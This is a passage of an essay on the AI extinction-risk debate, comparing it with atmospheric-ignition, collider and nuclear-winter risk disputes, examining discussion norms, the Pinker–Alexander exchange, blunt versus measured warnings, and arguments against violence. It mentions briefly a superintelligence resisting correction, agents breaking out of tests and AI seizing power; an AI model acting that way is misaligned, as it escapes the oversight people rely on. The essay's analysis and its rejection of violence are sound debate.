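P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument looks excellent, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first term of the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the number in the report. A risk of that size would have meant 6,500 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people alive at the time.

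Better physics alone can't lower this total much. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Putting that number into the formula in place of one in a billion still gives one in a million.

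A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a safety argument is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. But the chance of disaster given a flaw is a guess, and the result depends entirely on it. Strangelets may not exist even if a safety argument about them is mistaken. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected a mistake in one safety argument, the upper limit on the risk fell.

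Physicists can reduce the danger of a mistake by adding independent arguments. Giddings and Mangano did this for the LHC in 2008, arguing first that any tiny black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have already trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, without harm. If the black holes lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For all three arguments to fail, physicists would have to be wrong about several different things. Ord and colleagues still thought that outsiders should examine the case further, but the LHC started up that year.

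The laboratories chose reviewers from a field whose members wanted the results, so critics had reason to be suspicious. But the sceptics used the same physics as the reviewers and could publish their objections, and no rival industry stood to gain from stopping the colliders. The debate stayed small, and nearly all physicists ended up agreeing.

### Nuclear winter

Teller was also prominent in the nuclear winter debate, this time as a critic of the alarm. In 1983 Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study of how fires after a nuclear war would affect the climate. They predicted that soot from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out and would block sunlight for months. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that in the study's main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures fell to about −20°C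 within a month. The model was crude because it tracked the soot's vertical movement but not its spread around the globe.

Sagan described the study's findings to the public in *The Nuclear Winter*, an article in the Sunday magazine Parade, nearly eight weeks before Science published them. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), written for policymakers, he argued that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than others. He admitted that nobody could test this one by experiment, "at least not more than once". He reported that even 100 megatons, less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals, could have devastating effects if they fell on cities. He therefore wanted deep cuts in the arsenals, to fewer than 1,000 weapons according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), at a time when the superpowers had close to 50,000.

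Sagan acknowledged that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 percent, but left this out of his discussion "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out effects that would have made the cooling last longer. Teller and his colleagues had also exaggerated the danger in their 1946 report, but they were arguing that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so pessimistic assumptions made their conclusion stronger. Such assumptions make a conclusion easier to attack when the argument is that something is dangerous.

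Critics soon attacked the nuclear winter theory. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, recounts that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" but accepted that the climate might cool, arguing only that nobody could know. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember, according to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a sceptical blog. Sagan had thanked both men for discussing or reviewing a draft of his policy article. In a 1986 Wall Street Journal article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz quoted Sagan's own sentence about standards of evidence and declared the theory dead.

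Sagan's critics had interests as well. Some of the fiercest worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and was benefiting from President Reagan's military build-up. Sagan thought the possibility of nuclear winter required disarmament, while the Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that it made preventing war more important and that the United States must not relax its nuclear deterrent.

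Meanwhile other scientists improved the models. According to a National Academies volume, the National Research Council called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" in the mid-1980s and thought the effects were about as likely to be worse than its main estimate as milder. Ross writes that the large studies of those years softened the most extreme forecasts but still found that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling. Scouras and colleagues found a lull in publications from 1994 to 2006, after the Cold War ended. The quarrel died down even though nobody had settled the science, which suggests that political conflict had helped to keep it going. But a large nuclear war had also come to seem less likely, which may explain the lull just as well.

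Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with studies of a war between India and Pakistan. One group calculated that such a war would cool the world by up to 1.6°C. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos simulated the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. They assumed that the burning cities contained less fuel and that less soot would rise high enough to stay in the air. A third team, at Livermore, found more cooling than the Los Alamos scientists did, but the cooling didn't last as long as the first group had calculated.

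Ross argues that scientists' conclusions have followed their employers' interests, with universities and civilian agencies on one side and weapons laboratories on the other. The Livermore result fits this theory poorly, because one weapons laboratory contradicted another. Knowing who paid for a study gave people a reason to check its assumptions about fuel and smoke, but didn't show them which assumptions were right.

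In June 2025 the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, the report of a committee that Congress had requested. The committee found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and that scientists had done too little modelling. It ran no models of its own and did not say how much cooling any particular war would cause. Ross notes that most studies agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree over how much soot would get there. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

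The nuclear winter debate is the closest match to the AI debate because it combines unclear evidence, conflicting interests and enormous stakes. But the two sides largely agree on what to measure, such as how much material in a city would burn and how high the smoke from large fires rises.

### Where AI differs

| Case | Accepted theory | Conflict of interest | Ability to test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
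| Atmospheric ignition | Yes, nuclear physics | The bomb's designers judged its safety, in secret | Calculations, then the bombs themselves | Settled |
| Colliders | Mostly, with gaps about strangelets and black holes | Laboratories commissioned their own reviews | Cosmic rays and old stars | Nearly all physicists agree |
| Nuclear winter | Yes for the climate, less for fires and smoke | Weapons laboratories against advocates of disarmament | Parts of the chain only | Still disputed after four decades |
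| AI extinction | No | AI companies, investors and campaigners | Present systems only | Open |

The most important difference is that AI researchers have no agreed theory, and nobody has an equation that predicts whether a superintelligence would resist correction. Teller and his colleagues could calculate whether the energy gained would exceed the energy lost. Climate scientists disagree about the numbers for each step of nuclear winter, but they agree on the steps themselves.

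This also changes how the formula works. For colliders, Ord and colleagues worried about the small chance that a strong argument was wrong. Suppose an AI company argued that its next system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If there were a 10 percent chance that this argument was flawed, and a 5 percent chance of extinction if it was, the risk would be about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the company's figure. Nobody can check either percentage, so the result depends on personal judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also points out that, unlike in the collider case, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". AI researchers have not agreed on a reassuring estimate, whereas the collider debate was about whether to trust one.

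AI also promises far larger commercial benefits. Brookhaven's physicists stood to lose research time if their collider started late. The weapons laboratories had budgets to protect, but no one expected to make money from a nuclear war. AI companies sell the same systems that might be dangerous, and investors have put large sums into them. Delaying AI may also mean that patients die whom it could have helped save, whereas waiting for a better argument about strangelets would only have delayed discoveries about quarks a little.

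## Which norms of discussion come under strain, and why

People who argue honestly follow norms they seldom state. They answer an argument without guessing at the motive behind it, and they stay polite. They expect whoever makes a surprising claim to prove it, and they defer to people who know the subject. They judge a claim separately from its implications and don't reopen points that others have settled. These norms work in most discussions because somebody can check the answer or because leaving the question open does little harm. In the debate about AI extinction risk, nobody can check the answer, and leaving the question open could do serious harm.

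### Good faith

The norm of presuming good faith rules out attributing bad motives to opponents, which anyone can do in much less time than it takes to read what they wrote. Mathematicians can follow this norm easily because they can check a rival's proof even if they think the rival is a fraud. In debates about AI extinction risk, nobody can check the conclusion and billions of dollars depend on it, so motives are among the few things left to examine.

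Raymond Arnold noticed that people start explaining their opponents' views psychologically at different times. Some have argued for years and feel that both sides have made their technical arguments, so they think the best remaining explanation for an opponent's disagreement is psychological. Others took part in different conversations, or came later, and wonder why anyone is speculating about their minds when the technical argument has barely begun.

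In the comments on a 2023 LessWrong post, *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, one reader complained that none of the people who disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky ever pointed to a specific flaw in his reasoning. Another replied with a link to his own post of about 12,000 words, in which he had done that.

Accusations about motives come from every side. Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, urged readers to search a book by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, for errors that were "perhaps intentionally concealed" (quoted in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, 2019). In October 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that opponents of AI safety were relying mainly on personal attacks. People who share the fear of AI also attack each other's character. Michael Vassar, a former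 colleague of Yudkowsky's, puts the probability of AI doom in the tens of percents, but he called the people who want to pause AI "bad people" in an interview with the podcaster Shapira, *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*.

Nearly everyone in the debate has a possible discreditable motive, so readers can rarely decide whom to believe by looking at motives. This is a good reason to keep answering arguments, which people can do without believing that their opponents are honest. A judge, for example, hears out a defendant she thinks is lying, in case she is wrong.

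### Politeness

Politeness keeps people on speaking terms. Arnold thinks that professional politeness usually hides conflicts without resolving them, and that professions have few agreed ways to have a serious conflict openly while still thinking clearly.

Norms of politeness come under strain when softening a criticism hides a serious danger. Suppose a researcher believes that a colleague's project makes human extinction more likely. To be polite, she tells him only that she has "some concerns about the direction". He takes this for a minor reservation and carries on. The misunderstanding would do little harm if the project were an advertising campaign, but here it could leave a risk of extinction unaddressed.

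Airlines had a similar problem with co-pilots who hinted too politely that the aircraft was in danger, and they now train crews to state danger plainly. But a captain who doubts a co-pilot's warning about fuel can check the gauge. A researcher who warns a colleague about extinction risk from AI has no comparable measurement to show, so the colleague may hear a plain warning only as an accusation.

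Open hostility also makes mistakes harder to find. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recounts that a few months before the computer scientist Scott Aaronson began working on AI safety in 2022, he thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He then discovered that the two communities "despise each other". People who despise each other tend to stop reading each other, so they lose the critics most likely to find their mistakes.

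A researcher could be both civil and clear by saying, "I think your project makes it more likely that everyone will die, and I'd like to show you why," but few people would find that easy to say to a colleague.

### The burden of proof

People who make surprising claims are expected to prove them, because otherwise anyone could invent a danger and demand that everyone else disprove it. But this norm works only if people agree about which claim is surprising, and if the person who makes it could in principle find the proof. In the debate about AI extinction risk, neither condition holds because the evidence is unclear.

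Each side of the debate can sincerely ask the other to prove its claim, because which claim seems surprising depends on what AI is compared to. Someone who sees AI as the latest in a long series of technologies is surprised by the claim that it will kill everyone, while the claim that people will stay in charge surprises someone who compares AI to a new and more intelligent species.

Neither side can conclusively prove its case before superintelligence is built. The only conclusive proof that superintelligence is deadly would be a superintelligence that killed people, and by then the proof would be useless. If governments demand proof of danger before they act, development will continue. Demanding proof of safety would stop development, because the proof would have to cover systems that nobody has built, in situations that nobody has foreseen. Either demand settles the policy before anyone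 has looked at the evidence, even though it sounds like a request for evidence. A drug regulator can fairly ask a company to prove that a pill is safe, because the company can run a trial and a good pill will usually pass.

In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) argues that Pinker's early criticism of AI safety had a similar problem. Pinker worried that the subject would consume resources. Freitas-Groff replied that this begs the question, since spending money on AI risk is a waste only if the risk isn't serious.

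Courts choose their burden of proof by comparing how bad two mistakes would be. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose that halting a harmless system costs C, that failing to halt a lethal one costs L, and that a halt would prevent the deaths. A government should then halt the system if the probability that it is lethal is above

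C / (C + L).

If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10 percent, and if L is 999 times C, it is 0.1 percent. Two people who agree that the probability is 2 percent could place the burden of proof on opposite sides because they disagree about the ratio of L to C. They may not notice this disagreement if they argue about who has to prove what.

The norm still works for narrower claims. A company that says its test agents cannot communicate with one another can let outsiders inspect the set-up, and the attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to ask it to. A campaigner who says that a chatbot deceived its users can produce the transcripts.

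### Deference to the qualified

Deferring to experts protects people from their own ignorance if they can tell who the experts are without first deciding who is right. Laypeople's usual tests, such as credentials and track records, help only a little with AI extinction risk. Because the evidence is unclear, people can also disagree about which subjects count as relevant expertise.

The two sides judge expertise by different standards, both reasonable, and each has chosen the one it meets. In a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that discussions of the AI threat were cut off from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology and the history of technology. A cognitive psychologist like Pinker is well qualified by that standard, but an amateur by the standard of some LessWrong readers. One of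 them, commenting on the 2022 exchange *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, was saddened that he had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with core concepts such as instrumental convergence and corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

Conflicts of interest make the choice harder, because the people who know most about the newest systems often work for the companies that sell them. Ball describes a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that a risk of more than 10 percent within a decade was "not unreasonable". The presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball objects that broadcasters treat critics of the industry differently, ignoring them or putting them in a "sceptics box". An interviewer could defer to Hinton's knowledge of neural networks and still ask him where the figure comes from.

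Some people apply the norm in reverse and discount an argument because of where it comes from. In The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, a critic of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares admits he cannot forget that their argument comes from the community that produced Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. A community's odd ideas may be a reason to read its work later, but they don't refute any particular argument. The critic goes on to give reasons of his own.

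The norm of deferring to experts is easier to defend if people divide the question of extinction risk into parts. Virologists know how hard it is to make a deadly pathogen, security engineers know how agents break out of a test, and machine learning researchers know how training changes a model's behaviour. A layperson can sensibly defer to each group on its own subject, but nobody has the relevant experience to say whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

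### Claims and their implications

On LessWrong, people expect others to consider a claim by itself, without asking what it might be used to justify. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* calls this a decoupling norm, a term it takes from Chris Leong. Under a contextualising norm, a speaker has to address the implications too, and leaving them out looks careless or evasive.

The post gives the example of someone who says that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, all else equal. Philosophers comparing outcomes would not take this as approval of murdering old people to protect children from accidents, but some listeners in a political discussion would, unless the speaker ruled it out.

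Decoupling lets people follow an argument to a conclusion they dislike. It depends on listeners not using the conclusion for other purposes, but in political conflicts many people do. One reader predicted that people would use Nick Bostrom's calculations about when to launch superintelligence in this way.

The post also gives good reasons for distrusting decoupled claims. People can spread a stereotype by saying true things about a few unusual members of a group. They can also steer a discussion towards a hypothetical that their opponents have to disprove, and say they were "just asking questions" if anyone objects.

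The norm under the most strain is that of treating conditional claims as conditional. If a researcher says that a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if the risk were 10 percent, many people will hear that the risk is 10 percent and that she wants a ten-year delay. One reader of the post thought this happens because most people can't hold two statements and the relation between them in mind at once. Another suspected that people refuse to consider a condition they believe is false. The second explanation seems more plausible for AI, since many people who don't expect superintelligence see no point in discussing what it would do.

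The probability of extinction doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the remedies. Hating the idea of a world regulator is not a reason to think AI is safe, and someone who thinks the risk is high but opposes a pause needs to be able to say both. The post advises people in policy debates to state what they are not endorsing. For example, a speaker who thinks a war would be better than some other outcome might add that she still opposes starting one, because people gave her the power to do so on the understanding that she wouldn't.

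### Settled points

A physics seminar could not make progress if every newcomer could reopen the conservation of energy. Physicists can refuse because experiments settled the point and textbooks describe the experiments. People who argue about AI risk have no such feedback, as the reply to Arnold's note pointed out. According to the reply, a community needs some shared works to build on and some examples of good reasoning to imitate. LessWrong's members have chosen theirs by convention, so newcomers must read certain works to follow the conversation, although people still dispute whether those works are any good.

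Ideas that look settled inside a community may not look settled to outsiders. The LessWrong readers who criticised Pinker thought he had ignored ideas that others had explained long ago, but one of them also wondered what good, widely shared introductions to those ideas existed. Barnett and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to answer critics who think their company will destroy the world. They found "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that united these critics.

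People can disagree even about which questions need settling. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". They think the word doesn't matter, presumably because Stockfish will beat a human player either way. The critic in The Hinternet thinks it matters a great deal, because much of their argument makes sense only if AI systems really want things.

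Events settle some points. In 2022 people argued about whether larger language models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple arithmetic, and later models did. People no longer need to repeat that argument, because they can show newcomers the results.

### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He said Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back.

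In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to take part in a formal debate with an audience vote. He wrote that such debates are a spectator sport that reduces a complex issue to two sides, rewards clever put-downs, encourages people to think about who is dominating whom, and depends on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, where his opponent Malcolm Gladwell began by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't find the debate edifying. Alexander had wanted to bet on the result, and Pinker answered that people should bet on verifiable predictions.

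Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing about AI was dishonourable, and wanted to read it aloud to Pinker on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

Pinker's letter also gave four arguments, one of which was that people who predict doom wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, adds that Pinker thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints. He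 thinks careful engineering, independent oversight and human control will do more to address them than predictions of doom will.

Alexander answered the argument about intelligence by pointing to Pinker's past predictions about AI. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* includes Aaronson's recollection that in the 2022 exchange, Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and in 2023 doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Alexander puts the burden of proof on Pinker by arguing that people should now assume each generation will be better than the last, unless someone has a good argument for why progress will stop at a particular point.

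Alexander also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on a range of tests. He recalled a 2017 spoof paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. That reasoning fails, since a cruise ship is larger than a person.

The record is strong evidence that Pinker underestimated language models, as he now admits. The common factor among weak and strong AI models is weaker evidence. Among children aged 4 to 18, those with larger vocabularies tend to be better at arithmetic and at throwing a ball, because older children are better at nearly everything. The common factor among AI models may show only that developers improved many abilities at once. It also can't show how much a very intelligent system could achieve without waiting for new experiments, which was the other half of Pinker's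 argument.

Alexander and Pinker both appeal to the norm of answering arguments rather than attacking the people who make them. Alexander accuses Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker replies that he never called Alexander names and apologises for any offence. He stands by his view that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous, and distinguishes attacking an idea from attacking a person.

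That distinction is sound, but it doesn't cover everything on Alexander's list. "You are afraid because you are male" is a claim about a person. If Pinker only passed such claims on, whether he shares responsibility for them depends on the norm readers apply. Readers who decouple will judge him only by his own claims, while those who consider context will also consider the effect of a famous professor repeating other people's. His 2023 passage is a harder case because he accuses a community of a "bad epistemic habit" but also describes the habit. He says they add one dubious assumption after another to a long chain of reasoning, and readers can check whether a given argument does this.

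Alexander used to advise against taking such things personally. *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, includes a passage in which Alexander mocked people who had "lost all respect" for Pinker over AI. He told them to treat Pinker as a black box that produces ideas and just evaluate the ideas, which leaves no room for judging whether Pinker behaved dishonourably. The stakes probably explain the change, since someone who sees a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone has a reason to care how a popular author influences the public.

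By October, Pinker's refusal had itself become a subject of debate. Shapira devoted part of a podcast, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, to whether Pinker owed the other side a debate. In November, Pinker (2026) replied to Alexander at far greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and headed his opening section "Really? Really?" Pinker says Alexander has put the probability of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". Robbins, writing in Rand's voice, observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. This makes them sound closer than they are, since Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI development.

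### Proposed rules

One proposal is that people state their cruxes, the beliefs on which their conclusions depend. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration found few cruxes that would bring the two sides closer, but stating cruxes can still keep people from arguing about the wrong thing. Pinker has conceded that he underestimated language models, but he still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction. How capable AI becomes is therefore probably not his crux, and Alexander could win that argument without changing Pinker's mind. Pinker's crux is more likely to be his belief that an AI would need a desire to dominate before it became dangerous. People who accept instrumental convergence think almost any goal would be enough to make an AI dangerous.

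People could also demand evidence for claims about motives. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* notes that where decoupling is the norm, an accusation of bad faith already requires strong justification. An error in Pinker's book is evidence that he made a mistake, but to show that he concealed it, Torres would need more, such as a letter pointing it out to him before publication. But the best evidence about motives is usually private, so a strict rule would protect honest people from smears and also protect a company whose executives say one thing in public and another in meetings, at least until someone resigns and reveals it.

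A more ambitious idea is to publish rules for everyone to follow. Duncan Sabien posted such a list, "Basics of Rationalist Discourse", on LessWrong in 2023. Among other things, he asks people to separate what they observed from what they inferred, and to be especially careful when describing what goes on in other people's minds.

Critics can fairly object that such rules favour the way their proponents already think and fault the other side's reasoning. A rule that everyone should attach a probability to their claims suits Alexander, but would require Pinker to give numbers he considers meaningless. The writer who replied to Arnold admitted that his own remedy, a stricter demand for empirical evidence, favoured his own way of thinking. Barnett and colleagues' essay makes a similar demand. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who accept only one kind of evidence,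 and linked to his writing on "logical rudeness".

The economist Tyler Cowen made a broader version of this complaint in 2023, which a reader quoted under the LessWrong post. He wrote that people who argue about advanced AI need to "radically expand the kinds of arguments they are able to process", and asked why so few clergy, politicians and historians had signed a call for a pause. Another reader replied that the signatories did include historians, philosophers and priests. Even so, a historian who argues from cases may do badly under discussion rules written for people who argue from premises.

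Some modest rules of discussion don't favour either style. For example, Alexander quoted Pinker's argument about intelligence in full before answering it, so readers could see whether he had addressed it. He could not have done that nearly as well on stage.

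## Plain warnings, cautious messages and the claim that belief implies violence

People who believe that AI may well kill everyone can sound unhinged if they say so bluntly in public, but a softer warning can leave listeners thinking that the danger is mild. The choice became harder in April 2026, when a man attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some commentators blamed apocalyptic talk about AI.

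### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks many people who understand the danger are too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he advises them to state what they actually believe, "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. His advice concerns the content of a warning rather than its tone, so a speaker can be polite to a senator, tell him he needn't agree, and work with him on other things, as long as she names what she thinks is the main problem.

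Soares thinks listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches them to treat it as shameful. He says nobody has to present the concern as a fringe view, because Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share it. He also thinks people become suspicious when a proposal doesn't match the danger behind it. He gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. If legislators hear that everyone might die and that the remedy is an annual report, they may wonder what the bill is really for.

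He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI systems might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity and could start doing so in as little as three years.

If 40 of a senator's 100 advisers privately consider the risk serious, but 30 of those 40 soften their views in public, the senator hears only ten serious warnings and might conclude that few experts are worried. The advisers hear the same ten warnings, which gives each of them another reason to keep quiet. Softening their views may protect the advisers' reputations, but it also hides from the senator how worried they are as a group.

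Soares's main evidence that bluntness works is the response to his book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the people in AI and elected officials they asked declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Soares reports all of this himself. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt warning, but they can't show that it persuades people better than a measured one, because nobody asked a similar group to endorse a milder book.

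The failure of SB 1047 is no easier to interpret. California's legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One of its drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that it had failed because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a new industry. He cites remarks by Senator Ted Cruz and Vice President JD Vance about competition with China and the power of established firms, but neither man had a vote on the bill. Soares admits that he and his friend each read the events as support for what they already thought.

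### The case for measured language

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive warned against "doomerism" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for thinking about AI risk in "a quasi-religious way". He thinks some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and put others off with language that resembled religion or science fiction.

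According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei also warned in the essay against dismissing the risks, and called it plausible that AI's unpredictability would lead to disaster, for instance if AI itself seized power.

He is right that fatalism can be self-fulfilling, since someone who thinks nothing can lower the risk has no reason to try. But someone can think the risk is high and still think it can be lowered. A doctor who tells a smoker that cigarettes will probably kill him is trying to get him to stop, and Soares campaigns because he thinks humanity can still change course.

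In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei tries to look like the reasonable man between two extremes while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". The word "quasi-religious" deserves this criticism, because it describes how people think without addressing their reasons. Amodei's complaint about science-fiction language is easier to defend. A listener who knows killer robots only from films may stop listening when they are mentioned, even if the argument is good.

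Blunt speakers can also lose credibility if they treat disputed claims as obvious. One reader of Soares's post had given such a talk, and somebody criticised him for it in a blog post. The reader advises people to state their concerns plainly but to signal which parts a listener might reasonably doubt. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe. Yet in the same discussion he wrote that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance of danger is really small. Another reader named a well-informed critic who puts it at around 1 percent. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate are further counterexamples.

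People with low estimates of the risk find it harder to be both candid and persuasive. A reader warned Soares that audiences distrust the sentence "you should care even if the chance is tiny", because it sounds like Pascal's mugging. Soares thinks people do damage by saying this when they privately believe the danger is large. But someone who really puts the risk at 1 percent has little else to say. Even if everyone speaks candidly, the people with the highest estimates will give the most gripping warnings, and audiences will probably remember those best.

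Some people soften their warnings because they fear causing panic. Polls show little sign of panic, since most voters who think extinction likely still put other issues first. But polls can't rule out that a few people will react in extreme ways.

A measured message also makes it easier to build a coalition. A union worried about jobs and a town that opposes a data center can work with people who fear extinction, as long as nobody insists on making extinction the focus. But such allies may want policies that do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky recalls being asked about a proposed national ban on new data centers. He answered that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center in another country. The proposal's backers later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He isn't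 certain that his answer was the reason, but a vaguer one would have given them no reason to look for that gap.

Experiments with warnings about AI have had mixed results. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but Field's short warnings had no clear effect. To test Soares's advice directly, researchers would have to give one group a blunt warning and a similar group a softened version of it, then ask both groups weeks later what they believed and whom they trusted. The delay matters because a blunt warning could attract attention at first but reduce trust later.

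### When emphasis becomes deception

Everyone who speaks in public leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. Suppose an adviser who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20 percent meets a senator whose committee deals with cybersecurity. She could spend the hour on AI-assisted hacking, because the committee can do something about it, and answer frankly if he asks what worries her most. That would be a choice of emphasis, but telling him that hacking was her greatest worry would be a lie.

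She could also say that AI carries "some tail risks", knowing that he will take this to mean one chance in ten thousand. Every word might be defensible, but she would be deceiving him, because she expects him to form a false belief about something that matters to his decision. Soares similarly suggests testing whether speakers have conveyed the core of the situation, and how dire it is, as they see it.

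It is harder to say how much she should tell the senator if she supports a reporting law mainly because she hopes it will lead to a ban on superintelligence. Legislators know that people support bills for many reasons, and she needn't list all of hers. But if she hides this aim because he would vote differently if he knew, she is misleading him, and he will have good reason to distrust her next modest proposal.

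Exaggeration fails the same test. A campaigner who puts the risk at 5 percent but tells people that AI will kill us all misleads them as badly as the adviser who speaks of tail risks.

Jacob Coxon was complaining about this kind of deception when he said that senior people in the industry sound calmer in public than in private. Someone who speaks cautiously to everyone may just be cautious, but when the message changes with the audience, the people who hear the milder version have reason to feel deceived.

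### "If you believed this, you would use violence"

People who doubt the danger sometimes challenge those who fear it by saying that anyone who really thought AI would kill everyone would be attacking AI companies. The argument needs three premises:

1. The person believes that AI is likely to kill everyone.
2. Violence would reduce that risk.
3. No moral limit forbids it.

Peaceful behaviour shows only that a person rejects at least one of the three premises, which may be the second or the third. Critics usually conclude from it that people who warn about extinction can't really believe their own warnings. Yudkowsky points out that people in 1945 feared that nuclear weapons would spread to every country and that somebody would eventually use them. Those people worked for agreements to limit the spread of the weapons. They didn't attack the owners of uranium-mining companies to prove their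 sincerity.

Other critics argue that the belief must be false because it would justify terrible acts. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning deranged, since a claim can be true even if somebody could use it to argue for violence.

In rare cases, a person accepts all three premises and treats the conclusion as permission for violence. This reasoning fails even if extinction is likely, because an action helps only if it lowers the risk, and Yudkowsky argues that violence would not. If one executive left, the company would replace him, and if one company closed, its researchers would join others and Nvidia would sell the chips to somebody else. He adds that stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

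A reader defending local political campaigns thought this understated the value of delay, because a few extra months might give governments time to agree on a law. Another replied that peaceful local efforts can build a coalition, while violence makes one harder to build. If so, violence could raise the risk even if it delayed a company.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, written before the attack on Altman's home, predicts that violence would raise the risk of extinction from AI. AI companies would cancel outside audits, citing security, and treat worried employees as potential threats. Governments would move decisions about AI into secret meetings. Frightened executives would hurry. China's government would refuse to deal with any movement linked to violence, which would end the slim hope of an international agreement.

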